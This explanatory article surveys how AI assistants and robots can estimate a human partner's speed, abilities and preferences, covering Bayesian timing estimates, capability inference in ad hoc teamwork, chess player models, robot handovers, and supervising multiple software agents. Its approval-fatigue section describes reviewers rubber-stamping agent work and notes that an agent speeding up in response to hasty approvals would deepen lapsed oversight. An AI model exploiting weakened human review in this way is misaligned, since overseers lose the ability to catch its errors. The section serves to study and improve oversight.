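The 30-second prior is the optimal-partner assumption, since 30 seconds is the planner's own time. With a spread of 0.3, it does limited harm, because the estimate makes up most of the difference after ten parts. Overconfidence does more harm. With a spread of 0.1, the prior counts for as much as 16 observed parts, and an assistant that starts at 55 seconds needs 90 parts to reach the estimate that a spread of 0.3 would have given it after ten. Ben would take nearly two hours to sort 90 parts. A language model that is overconfident about what a 58-year-old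 worker can do has in effect set the spread too low.

Setting the spread too high makes the assistant overreact to a single observation. Suppose Ben's first part is an awkward one that takes him 150 seconds. The estimate rises to 79 seconds with a spread of 0.3, but to 131 seconds with a spread of 1.0. The best source for the spread is the records of earlier workers, so a good individual estimate still depends on data about other people.

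The formula also assumes that Ben's speed never changes. Suppose he sorts 50 parts at his usual pace, then tires and takes about 100 seconds for each of the next ten. The estimate will be only 74 seconds, because the older parts outweigh the recent ones. The usual remedy is to give older times less weight, which helps the assistant detect fatigue sooner but makes its estimate fluctuate more when his speed is constant.

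Ability takes longer to learn than speed because each part shows only whether the person got it right or wrong. Suppose the assistant starts with an estimate of 70% and gives it the weight of ten parts. If Ben then gets five of ten parts right, the new estimate is (7 + 5)/20, or 60%. Even without a starting estimate, a success rate of 50% measured over ten parts has a standard error of 16 percentage points. Somebody also has to check the parts, whereas the assistant can record times without help.

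### Working out what a partner can do

An assistant that times Ben at the sorting bench doesn't learn whether he can drive a forklift. In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) set out to estimate capabilities that carry over from one task to another. *Ad hoc teamwork* means joining an unfamiliar partner without prior agreement and adapting during the work. Their method, CE-CM (Capability Estimation via Contextual Models), doesn't require training with a population of partners or specifying the partner's capabilities by hand.

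CE-CM represents the partner as a *capability vector*, a list of ones and zeros. A one means that the partner has a capability, such as picking things up in the kitchen, and a zero means that they lack it. If an action needs a capability the partner lacks, attempting it changes nothing. After each task, the program does the following:

1. It draws 500 possible capability vectors at random.
2. For each vector, it runs its planner on the task the team has just finished and simulates how the team would have done it if the partner had exactly those capabilities.
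3. It compares each simulation with what the team really did and keeps the vectors whose simulations were similar enough.
4. It pools the vectors it has kept from all tasks so far. If 30 out of 40 include washing dishes in the kitchen, it puts the probability that the partner can do this at 75%. It credits the partner with every capability whose probability is above 50%.
5. It plans the next task for both of them on that basis, but carries out only its own part.

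This is a form of *approximate Bayesian computation*, which simulates behavior under each hypothesis and compares it with the observed behavior, instead of calculating how probable the observed behavior is. It can detect an inability that nobody has demonstrated. If the partner walks past a dirty bowl in the study that a fully capable person would have picked up, simulations with a fully capable partner match the observation poorly, so the program tends to reject them. This reasoning works only if the partner did not leave the bowl by choice.

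Tisnikar and colleagues first tested CE-CM in a simulated apartment, where a robot and a human partner put away a plate, a bowl, a toothbrush and a blanket. They defined 20 capabilities by pairing four actions (moving, picking up, putting down and washing) with each of five rooms. One simulated partner could handle objects only in the kitchen and bathroom. The other could do everything except put things down in the bedroom and living room.

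The share of capabilities that the program got wrong fell almost to zero within five tasks for both partners. A program that credited the partner only with capabilities they had already shown learned more slowly. The simulated human could also correct the robot when their plans conflicted. They corrected about 75% of actions at first, but after five tasks this fell below 5% for the less capable partner and below 30% for the more capable one. Many of the remaining corrections were about the order of the work rather than who should do it.

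This was an easy test because the simulated human used a planner like the robot's, and the robot had the cost of every action for both of them. Once the robot had correctly estimated the human's capabilities, it could predict the human's plan almost exactly.

The second test used a version of Overcooked with higher-level commands such as "get tomato", "chop" and "deliver". Three kitchens and three recipes made nine tasks, and the program learned from five of them with simulated partners. Its estimates of the partners' ten capabilities then had an error between 0.18 and 0.20. Two of the three partners each lacked three capabilities, so assuming that they could do everything would have given an error of 0.30. CE-CM also assigned partners far fewer impossible actions, and its plans for the four unseen tasks were more often feasible.

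However, better knowledge of the partner improved coordination very little. The share of corrected actions hardly changed for two of the three partners and fell only slightly for the third. Overcooked usually offers several good ways to make a dish, and knowing what a partner can do does not reveal which way they will choose.

### The test with people

Tisnikar and colleagues then recorded 15 people playing 15 games each. Each person played five games under each of three sets of restrictions, which were listed on the screen. Their partner was a program that announced its next action, which they could overrule. The researchers ran CE-CM on the recordings afterwards, so the study measures how well CE-CM identified the restrictions but not whether people would have worked better with it.

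CE-CM did badly because it kept part of the optimal-partner assumption. It allowed for people being unable to do some things, but assumed they would do everything else optimally. People rarely played as the planner predicted, even when the capability vector was right, so the program usually kept fewer than ten of its 500 vectors per task and often failed to update its estimate at all.

The researchers designed an extension, CE-CM-Div, for this problem. For each capability vector, it simulates up to 50 different ways a team could do the task, and it keeps the vector if any simulation resembles what happened. After five tasks, it had kept between 120 and 175 vectors, and its errors were much lower. The last column shows the error from assuming that people could do everything.

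| What participants could not do | CE-CM | CE-CM-Div | Assuming full capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle vegetables | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Cut or deliver | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| Handle plates or deliver | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

The middle row has a range because "cut" could cover chopping, the two knives or all three, which are separate capabilities. Tossing a coin for each capability would give an error of 0.50 on average, so CE-CM was about as good as guessing in two cases and worse in the third. CE-CM-Div was a large improvement, but it barely beat assuming full capability, which takes no data or computation. With ten capabilities, the difference between 0.27 and 0.30 is less than a third of one capability.

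Two estimates with the same total error may still have different consequences. Assuming full capability misses all three of the partner's real restrictions, while a program with the same error might find two of them and wrongly add two others. The program's estimate would be better if the partner's failures do serious harm and the AI can easily do the extra work itself, but worse if being wrongly denied work bothers the partner. The study reports only the total error, so it doesn't show whether CE-CM-Div tends to miss real restrictions or add false ones.

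Considering different ways of playing for each capability vector helped CE-CM-Div, but it probably also makes further improvement difficult, because the more ways it considers, the easier it is for a wrong vector to match by chance. A moderate amount of variety gave the best estimates.

CE-CM also leaves out much of what the assistant needs to know about Ben. It doesn't measure speed, so a partner who takes 70 seconds over an action looks the same as one who takes 40. It can't represent partial skill either, so although Ben sorts half his parts correctly, the program would have to record that he can sort or that he can't. The inability in the study was artificial, because participants were following rules on a screen. People with a real limitation may try and fail, ask for help or find a way around it. An earlier method by some of the same researchers estimated continuous physical quantities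 from observation, so the approach is not limited in principle to yes-or-no judgments.

### How much data individual models need

Chess is the best place to study how much data it takes to model one person in detail, because websites store millions of people's games and the time taken over each move. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) described the original Maia, a set of models for players at different skill levels. A player's rating is an individual estimate of ability that the website updates after every game, but Maia makes the same predictions for everyone with the same rating.

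*Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) describes models made by training Maia further on one player's games. For players with 10,000 games, the individual models' top prediction matched the player's move 57.8% of the time, compared with 53.5% for the nearest standard Maia. With 40,000 games, the figures were 59.3% and 54.4%.

*Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that this kind of training needed about 5,000 games to beat the standard model, and that training on 1,000 games made the predictions worse. Playing 5,000 games takes around 1,000 hours, and fewer than 1% of players on the chess site Lichess have played that many.

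Tang and colleagues reduced the requirement to 20 games with a system called Maia4All. They first trained a model on *prototype players*, who had long records and covered the whole range of ratings, and represented each prototype's style as a list of numbers. For a new player, the system finds the most similar prototypes, averages their numbers as a starting point, and then adjusts only those numbers to fit the new player's games. This is the same idea as Ben's prior, except that the starting point comes from the most similar people instead of from everyone.

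With 20 games, Maia4All predicted 53.2% of moves, compared with 51.5% for Maia-2, the rating-based model it started from. With 500 games it reached 53.7%, so most of the gain came from the first 20. Tang and colleagues call the gain from 20 games comparable to earlier gains from 5,000. However, *Matilda* (2026), a later chess paper, reports those earlier gains as four to five percentage points, more than twice Maia4All's 1.7 points from 20 games. Learning from only 20 games also depends on the prototypes, who contributed up to 2,500 games each. An assistant at Ben's factory could use the same method only if the factory already had long records of other workers.

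Improving the general model can help more than personalizing it. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which uses only the position, recent moves and the two players' ratings. It predicted 57.1% of moves on a test where Maia-2 predicted 52.0%. That gain of about five points is nearly three times Maia4All's gain from 20 games of personal data. Personal data might improve Maia-3 too, but someone building an assistant from scratch should probably build a good general model first.

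Recognizing a person is also much easier than predicting them. From about 20 games, Maia4All's matching network could pick the right player out of 1,100 candidates 89% of the time. Its move predictions improved by less than two points because people don't always make the same move in the same position. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticizes move accuracy as a measure because it ignores this natural variation.

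Skill is hard to judge from a short sample. The program in *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) sorted players into seven skill groups based on each side's first eight moves in a game, and was right at most 31.7% of the time. Guessing among seven equal groups would be right 14% of the time. Opening moves are a poor test because players of very different skill often play the same ones. The assistant would likewise learn little about Ben's ability from his work on easy parts.

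### Predicting thinking time

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, built Allie, a chess program that predicts a person's moves and how long they will think about each one. They trained it on 91 million blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes. Its predicted thinking times had a correlation of 0.70 with people's actual times, but they tended to be too short. The researchers think this is because most blitz moves take under five seconds, so short predictions were usually close.

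Allie also uses these predictions to play at its opponent's level. It searches further ahead in positions where it predicts a person would think for longer. In games against 2,412 people, its playing strength differed from its opponents' by 49 rating points on average. The gap was 80 points when it searched the same amount on every move and 127 when it didn't search at all.

Allie's inputs include the players' ratings and the type of game, but not the time left on the clock. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, tested how much the clock matters by training two versions of a model, one with information about time and one without. Both predict how long a player will take to move, giving a probability for each second from 0 to 120 instead of a single time. Adding the time information reduced the average error from 3.45 seconds to 2.33. When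 players had less than 5% of their time left, they took 1.2 seconds per move on average. The model with the clock predicted 1.3 seconds, and the one without it predicted 3.1. *Otter* (2026) describes another model that uses remaining time, together with the last 20 moves.

Including the clock also improved predictions of mistakes. When players were nearly out of time, they blundered on 11.6% of moves. The model with the clock blundered on 11.4%, and the model without it on 9.5%. When Dziwniel and Lu gave the first model the same positions but changed the clock input to show plenty of time, its rate fell to 9.0%. The model had learned a speed-accuracy trade-off, at least for players in general. An assistant that measured Ben's accuracy at a relaxed pace and then hurried him would need a similar trade-off in its model of him to predict how many more parts he would put in the wrong bin.

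These are mostly models of typical players. Allie predicts the same thinking time for any two people with the same ratings who reach a position by the same moves in the same type of game. Dziwniel and Lu's model comes a little closer to an individual estimate because it also uses the times of the last eight half-moves, which can reflect how quickly someone is playing at the moment, but it keeps no record of a person from one game to the next. Although it was trained on 1.8 billion positions, it could not predict very precisely when a particular person would move. When players had more than half their time left, its average error was 2.55 seconds, and those players took only 4.5 seconds per move on average.

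## Following the person's pace: robot handovers and requests for approval

An assistant that can see its partner may not need to predict when they will finish. It can wait until Ben drops a part into a bin and then bring him the next one.

The alternative is a fixed rhythm, which works poorly when people differ in speed. At one part every 55 seconds, Ana waits 15 seconds for each part and Ben falls 15 seconds further behind. In an hour the assistant delivers about 65 parts to each of them, but Ana could have sorted 90, while Ben has sorted 51 and has 14 waiting in his tray. An assistant that brought a part whenever one of them finished would avoid both problems without needing an estimate of either person's speed. It would also adjust when an awkward part or tiredness slowed Ben down, without having to identify the cause.

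Following also has drawbacks. The assistant takes time to respond, so the person may have to wait. An assistant that only follows can't tell a manager when Ben will finish the batch or whether Ana should do it instead. If Ben is stuck on a part he will never be able to sort, the assistant will wait for as long as he keeps trying.

### How people agree on a handover

People follow one another's pace when they pass things by hand. *Toward Seamless Human–Robot Handovers* (Strabala, Lee and colleagues, 2013) divides a handover into three physical stages: approaching with the object, reaching out, and transferring it. During these stages, the giver and receiver have to agree on what they are passing, when and where.

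They can settle these questions in different orders. A patient who asks for a glass of water settles what will be handed over before the carer moves. Someone handing out flyers reaches toward a passer-by who hasn't yet agreed to take one. When a mechanic under a car holds out a hand, the assistant settles the timing by putting the wrench in it. When people pass buckets along a line to a fire, the rhythm of the work sets the timing, so nobody has to signal. A fixed rhythm suits the bucket line because everyone has the same short task. Ana and Ben also have the same task, but they take different amounts of time to do it.

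To find out which signals people use, Strabala and colleagues recorded 27 pairs putting away groceries and packing a picnic basket. They looked for cues that came before anyone reached out, and found four conditions that together gave an 89% chance that a handover would follow:

- The hand had not just received something, and neither person had recently passed an object by putting it on the table.
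- The giver was holding an object and not facing away from the receiver.
- The giver turned toward the receiver while the receiver was looking toward the giver.
- The giver was looking at the object or at the receiver.

On new recordings, a program using such cues correctly predicted 82% of the reaching movements. Eye contact was not essential, as long as both people were attending to the same thing. Most of the program's mistakes on the original recordings involved givers who held the object out without warning and expected the receiver to take it when able.

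Earlier measurements of grip force suggest that during the transfer itself, the giver takes care of the object and the receiver controls the timing. A robot that lets the receiver set the pace therefore acts roughly as a human giver would.

### Proactive, reactive and adaptive robots

Huang, Cakmak and Mutlu (2015), in *Adaptive Coordination Strategies for Human-Robot Handovers*, studied what givers do when the receiver is busy. Eight pairs of people unloaded a dish rack, one handing over plates and cups and the other putting them on a shelf. In half the trials, the receiver also had to match patterns on the dishes to places on the shelf, which took longer.

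The givers adapted by slowing their hands and, if that was not enough, by waiting. They paused 79 times in the 96 trials with the extra task. In 35 of these pauses, the giver was already holding the next dish close to the body. Givers waited with an arm stretched out toward the receiver only three times.

The researchers programmed a robot arm to do the same. A depth camera tracked the receiver's joints, and about 20 times a second the software compared the person's posture and hand speed with the recordings of the eight pairs. It found the 35 most similar moments and took a majority vote on what the person was doing. On pairs left out of its training data, it was right 85% of the time, or 92% if it discarded doubtful estimates. If the person was still putting a dish away after 1.36 seconds, the robot slowed down, and it stopped once it reached its waiting position.

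Twenty-four people then worked with this adaptive robot and two others. The *proactive* robot fetched the next dish and held it out whether or not the person was ready. The *reactive* robot did not start fetching until the person had finished. In the easy version of the task, people only put the dishes on a shelf. In the hard version, they had to solve an arithmetic problem on each dish to find out where it belonged.

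In the easy version, the three robots did equally well, since people could put a dish away faster than any of the robots could fetch one. In the hard version, teams performed best with the proactive robot, second best with the adaptive robot and worst with the reactive one. With the proactive robot, there was less idle time and more time with both partners working at once. But people rated it the least fluent, intelligent, aware and patient of the three. One participant found it stressful to be holding a plate and "still trying to figure out the problem" while the next one waited. Another found the reactive robot "almost too slow". The adaptive robot was about as well liked as the reactive one and wasted less time.

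How much the proactive robot's advantage matters depends on the work. In a home, people may care more about comfort than about saving a few seconds. The study's performance measures covered time but not accuracy, so some of the advantage may have come from people rushing their arithmetic.

The 1.36-second threshold was the average time that people in the first study took to put a dish away without the extra task. The robot used the same threshold for everyone, so it adapted to how busy a person was at that moment but not to lasting differences between people. A similar rule at the workbench might treat anyone who spends more than 55 seconds on a part as overloaded. With the spread of 0.4 used earlier for sorting times, Ben would exceed 55 seconds on 73% of his parts on an ordinary day, and Ana on 21% of hers. Ana could be struggling badly at 50 seconds a part and still not trigger the rule.

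Even so, a wrong threshold does less harm here than a wrong number in a schedule, because the robot keeps watching Ben. If it starts too early, it slows down and waits. It still makes a small false start with each part, which a personal threshold would avoid.

### Following still takes some prediction

A robot that has to cross a room can't respond instantly. In *Crafting with a Robot Assistant* (Tian, He and colleagues, 2023), 20 people built and painted a wooden birdhouse while a robot fetched materials in a basket. A hidden operator controlled the robot, so the study shows how a person would time the deliveries.

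The robot needed nine seconds to reach the participant. The operator usually waited for a signal, such as a wave, but sent the robot early when the participant seemed likely to finish within that time. If the participant seemed likely to take longer, the operator kept the robot on the far side of the room, because participants said they felt hurried when it stood beside them. Five of the 20 mentioned this pressure. Eight said the robot was slow or that they had to wait for it, and four wanted it to anticipate their needs more often.

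If the assistant at the workbench also took nine seconds and set off only when Ana finished, she would sort about 73 parts an hour instead of 90. To arrive on time, it would have to leave 31 seconds after she started, which requires an estimate of her speed. A simpler solution is to keep one spare part on the bench and replace it whenever she picks it up. The assistant then has until she finishes that part to fetch another. This works for small parts, but not for a hot dish or a heavy panel that someone has to take directly from the robot.

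Signals can also change as people get used to a robot. Twelve of Tian and colleagues' participants used more than one gesture to call it. Eleven of them switched to gestures that took less effort, such as a glance instead of a wave, and a robot that had learned only the wave would have missed the glance.

A robot handing an object to someone who is walking has to allow for even small delays. For *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) recorded 1,000 handovers from one person to another who was moving. Their robot compares the receiver's path with the recorded ones, predicts where a human giver's hand would go, and aims 0.14 seconds ahead to make up for its own lag. Eight people received objects after 3.2 seconds on average, compared with 6.9 seconds from a robot that handed them over only in a fixed area. They also rated the moving handovers more comfortable,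 at 4.3 out of 5 against 3.1. However, the robot used the same control settings for everyone, and the researchers say it needs to account for differences in height and walking speed.

### Letting people choose the settings

A robot can learn how someone prefers to be handed objects by asking them to compare handovers. Gupte, Suissa and Edan (2023), in *Optometrist's Algorithm for Personalizing Robot-Human Handovers*, borrowed the method that optometrists use to choose lenses. The robot performs two handovers that differ in one respect, the person picks the better one, and the robot tries another variation. The 30 participants tuned the robot's speed, the three coordinates of its hand position, and how hard they had to pull before it let go. Each participant needed about 40 handovers, which took 10 to 12 minutes.

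Most participants chose a speed above the middle of the range, a closer and lower position, and a lighter pull. A robot made slow as a precaution would have annoyed many of them. However, all the participants were healthy students or researchers aged 19 to 38.

To check whether the settings were personal, the researchers asked participants to tell their own handover from a slightly altered one. Participants succeeded 75% of the time when the speed differed, 58% when the pull differed and 53% when the position differed. Guessing would give 50%, so fine-tuning the position may have been unnecessary. The robot also spent less time idle after tuning, but by then people had practiced taking objects from it dozens of times, and no comparison group had practiced without tuning.

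These settings record a preference about the robot and are little help in predicting the person's speed. Ben might like a fast handover and still take 70 seconds to sort the part.

A robot can also learn the settings from people's behavior, so they don't have to answer questions. In *Maximising Coefficiency of Human-Robot Handovers through Reinforcement Learning* (Lagomarsino, Lorenzini and colleagues, 2023), a robot handed a mug to each of 12 people 50 times. It tried 12 combinations of angle, distance and speed, and scored each one by the person's reaction time, attention and posture and by its own energy use. Quick reactions and steady attention to the mug counted as signs of comfort.

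For nine of the 12 participants, the robot settled on the speed they later said they preferred. It also matched nine people's preferred distance and seven people's preferred angle. A robot choosing at random between the two speeds would match at least nine people about 7% of the time, so the speed result is encouraging but not strong evidence. Such signals can also mislead. One participant concentrated hard on the mug whatever the robot did, and another became more distracted when the robot's movements were easier to predict.

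However a robot learns the settings, they may not stay right for long. Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023), in *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot*, watched 68 newcomers take objects from a robot that let go when it felt a light pull. Some pulled straight away, some hesitated, and others just held the object, sometimes telling the robot to release it. Over eight handovers each, 48 of the 68 changed how they took the object, and 27 of them switched between pulling and holding. The experiment varied the objects and included mistakes by the robot, so familiarity may not explain every change. Still, a robot that classified people after one handover would soon have been wrong about many of them.

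### Receivers with limited arm mobility

Some differences between people are much larger than a preference for faster handovers. Ardón, Cabrera and colleagues (2021), in *Affordance-Aware Handovers with Human Arm Mobility Constraints*, showed 259 people videos of three kinds of handover and asked which they preferred. In the first, the robot stopped with the object 75 cm from the person's body. In the second, it stopped at 50 cm, and in the third, it brought the object as close to the person's hand as it safely could. In the second and third, the robot also left free the part of the object the person needed to hold.

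| Arm mobility | Preferred 75 cm | Preferred 50 cm | Preferred close to the hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 23.5% | 73.7% | 2.8% |
| Fairly high | 23.1% | 65.4% | 11.5% |
| Fairly low | 7.1% | 28.6% | 64.3% |
| Low | 3.2% | 16.1% | 80.7% |

More than 60% of all respondents preferred 50 cm, but only 16% of those with low mobility did. A robot built for the majority would use 50 cm for everyone. Ardón and colleagues instead ask users how well they can move their arms, which takes one question and no observation.

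The survey has limits. The respondents described their own mobility by picking an animation, and they watched videos instead of taking objects from a robot. Most were online workers, and nine came through a Scottish health charity. The percentages seem to exclude those nine, because the figures match whole numbers of people only when the nine are left out.

In the experiments with real robots described above, most participants were in their twenties or thirties, so the preference for speed may not hold for people who are frail or unsteady. *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (Leven, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) tested older people, but with a humanoid robot that guides them as they walk. Two handover projects each recruited 12 participants. In *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection* (2026), the robot turns a tool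 to suit the way the person is about to grasp it. In *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover* (2026), the robot decides when to let go by sensing contact, and participants wore blindfolds so that they could not easily compensate for its errors and make it look better than it is.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

People often fall behind when they work with software agents. A coding agent can write programs or ask permission to run commands faster than its user can check them. Like the robot with the dishes, it can offer the next piece of work immediately or wait until the person is ready.

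Robotics researchers have a formula for the number of machines one person can manage, which they call *fan-out*. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define it as

FO = (NT + IE) / IE

NT is the neglect time, how long a machine can work usefully without attention. IE is the interaction effort, roughly the time the person spends on the machine before it can carry on alone. Each machine takes up a fraction IE / (NT + IE) of the person's time, so the fan-out, the number of machines one person can manage, is (NT + IE) / IE.

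Suppose a coding agent works for 18 minutes and a person then needs two minutes to review the result. Fan-out is (18 + 2) / 2, or 10 agents. If a new model does the same work in four minutes, fan-out falls to three. The person's output doesn't change, because 10 agents that each finish every 20 minutes produce 30 pieces of work an hour, as do three agents that each finish every six minutes. In both cases the person is already reviewing one piece every two minutes without a break, so faster agents only make the queue longer.

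Reviewers differ in speed, just as sorters do. A colleague who needs six minutes per review can supervise four of the original agents. If their employer used their average of four minutes, the formula would give 5.5, and it might give each of them five agents. The quick reviewer would then be busy half the time, while the slow one would have 30 minutes of reviewing to do in every 24-minute cycle.

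The formula leaves out some of what makes supervising difficult. Olsen and Goodrich point out that interaction effort rises with the number of machines, because the person has to remember what each one is doing. Neglect time also depends on trust, since a user who doubts a robot will step in sooner. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, therefore separate how long a machine can run unaided from how long its supervisor thinks it can. If the reviewer above checks each agent after five minutes when it could run for 18, fan-out drops from 10 to 3.5. Perkins and colleagues found that the two most common versions of the formula overestimate how many robots people manage.

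A simulation study, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, found instead that the maximum team size was never below fan-out. The maximum also depended on how much interaction times varied and on the order in which the person handled requests. Simulated supervisors may lack the worry that leads people to check on a robot, which could explain some of the disagreement.

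### Approval fatigue

Fan-out has a more serious weakness when the interaction is a safety check, because the reviewer can reduce interaction effort by not checking properly. If the reviewer skims each piece of work in 30 seconds, fan-out rises from 10 to 37. A company that measured only how many agents each employee kept running would count this as an improvement.

Something like this may be happening in software projects. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, analyzed 11,429 reviews of code changes that AI agents had submitted to public projects in 2025. Among 400 people who had each done at least ten reviews, the share ending in approval rose from 30.1% in their earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the tenth of reviews whose reviewers had the least experience to 0.79 in the tenth whose reviewers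 had the most. Reviewers whose approval rates rose also tended to cut back on comments.

The agents may have improved, in which case it would be reasonable for reviewers to approve more and comment less. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so they could not rule this out. They found that approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

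The typical time between a submission and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This includes the time a change spent waiting in the queue, so it doesn't show that reviewers became three and a half times slower. The shorter comments suggest that they may have spent less time reading each change. To model a reviewer's speed, an assistant would need to know both when the reviewer opened the change and when they answered.

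Agents can ask for permission much more often than they hand over finished code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the user was approving. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. Slowing the agent down would help users keep up with the prompts but would not make the prompts clearer.

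An agent that follows its user's pace has to be careful about what it treats as a signal to continue. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and giving up on reviews when they were tired or short of time. A run of quick approvals might mean the user trusts the agent or has stopped reading. If the agent responded by working faster, it would make the second problem worse.

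Designers can also reduce the number of requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares systems by what they ask people to approve, how often, and what answers they allow. OpenAI's Codex, for instance, runs commands without approval inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and requests approval to act outside it. Other systems let the user edit an action before approving it. Fewer requests give people more time for each one, but this approach works only if the sandbox is secure and the system requests approval for the right actions.

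Experienced users already seem to supervise in a similar way. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They let it run and step in when something looks wrong. This gives the person control of the pace again, but it works only if they are watching and can stop the agent before it does something irreversible.

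## Telling what a person cannot do from what they choose not to do

Much of what people do at work, such as approving something quickly, has more than one possible explanation. This makes Ben's abilities hard to estimate, because the assistant sees what he does and has to infer what he could have done. If it can learn little about his abilities from his behavior, its model of him is hardly better than a guess about people in general.

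Better sensors don't remove the ambiguity between what a person can't do and what they choose not to do. In *It's your turn!* (2021), people handled parcels with a robot arm that stopped working during the task. The researchers had eye tracking, motion capture and video but still found it hard to say why a particular person had acted as they did. They began by describing what visibly happened.

### A heavy box

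Suppose Ben leaves a heavy box on the floor. He may be unable to lift it, able but reluctant, or able and willing but busy with something else. The table gives made-up probabilities for each case.

| | Cannot lift it | Able but reluctant | Able and willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability beforehand | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Chance of leaving the box on an ordinary occasion | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Chance of leaving it when the job is urgent | 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
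| **Probability after he leaves it once** | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| **After two ordinary occasions** | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| **After one ordinary and one urgent occasion** | 0.80 | 0.19 | under 0.01 |

The first result in bold comes from multiplying each starting probability by the chance below it. The products are 0.20, 0.24 and 0.05, which add up to 0.49. Dividing each by 0.49 makes them add up to 1.

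After Ben leaves the box on one ordinary occasion, the assistant can be fairly sure that he can't lift it or doesn't want to, but it has learned little about which. A second ordinary occasion hardly helps. Ben would have to leave the box on eight ordinary occasions before the probability that he can't lift it reached 0.80. Leaving it on one ordinary and one urgent occasion gives the same probability.

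An urgent occasion is also more likely to show that Ben can lift the box, which he would show by lifting it even once. After he has left it once, there is a 49% chance that he will lift it next time if the occasion is urgent, compared with 19% if it is ordinary.

The assistant therefore learns more from varied situations than from repeated ones. The calculation even overstates the value of repetition, because it assumes that a reluctant Ben makes a new decision each time. If he has a firm rule against lifting boxes on ordinary days, he will leave every box on those days, just as he would if he couldn't lift them.

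### Why behavior alone is not enough

The urgent occasion helped only because the table is based on the assumption that urgency usually overcomes reluctance. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that some such assumption is unavoidable.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person in two parts. The *reward function* scores every action in every situation and represents what the person wants. The *planner* turns those wants into actions, with whatever mistakes and biases the person has. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behavior, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behavior. So even if the assistant knew exactly what the person would do in every possible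 situation, it could not rule out any goal.

A natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes things worse. Three of the simplest explanations of Ben's behavior are absurd:

- He wants nothing in particular and just acts this way.
- He wants to do exactly what he does, and he does it perfectly.
- He wants the opposite of everything he does and always picks the worst action.

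Each of these explanations requires little more than a description of what Ben does, which every explanation has to contain. A realistic explanation is longer because it also has to describe his particular biases.

The theorem concerns flaws in planning, but the same ambiguity applies to weak muscles. Someone who dislikes lifting enough will leave the boxes untouched, just like someone who can't lift them. A failed attempt is better evidence of inability. If Ben heaves at the box and it doesn't move, he probably can't lift it, unless he is only pretending to try.

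In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice has a very good hand and matches Bob's bet. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, which favor her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and has concluded from his confident play that he holds the one hand that beats hers. In practice, we could find out by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but point out that we would already be making many assumptions about how people behave. They argue that people must share such assumptions, since we often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational.

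If nothing is going to change, the assistant may not need to know why Ben leaves boxes, because every explanation that fits his behavior so far predicts that he will leave the next one too. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a system that learned travelers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved its recommendations by 16% to 24%. The system could do this without establishing why each driver avoided a given road.

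The reason a person doesn't do something matters when conditions change. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) warns that if a model leaves out a constraint, the effects of that constraint can show up in the preferences it learns. For example, a model that doesn't record which commuters can climb stairs might learn that some of them dislike the subway. Its predictions would be accurate until the station got an elevator and those commuters could start using it. Similarly, if an assistant assumed that a worker disliked moving heavy boxes when he actually couldn't lift them, it might never suggest a hoist.

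### Assuming that the goal is known

Researchers have responded by adding assumptions and testing how much a program can then infer. CE-CM, the program that estimated partners' capabilities in a cooking game, relied on the assumption that people would plan much as it did, and it performed poorly when they used other strategies. Simulated robots avoid this problem because designers decide how the robots choose.

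In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two simulated robots carry an object together. One had a hidden limitation, such as a joint that turned only part of the way. A third robot, the helper, watched them and then took the unimpaired robot's place on a new task with obstacles. The helper had access to the goal and the robots' method of choosing movements, so it could assess how well each possible limitation explained what it had observed.

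The hardest version used robot arms on moving bases and had 475 possible limitations. After watching eight demonstrations, the helper succeeded on 63% of the new tasks. It succeeded on 70% when given the true limitation and on 26% with no information about its partner.

Watching both robots helped because the healthy one compensated for its partner. When the bases were fixed, watching both roughly halved the errors compared with watching only the limited robot. Similarly, if Ana fetches heavy boxes at the workbench before Ben gets to them, that might suggest he cannot lift them. But she might do it because she knows he hates lifting. Ye and colleagues could rule out such explanations because they had generated the demonstrations with the same model of behavior that the helper used to interpret them.

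### Learning a person's biases

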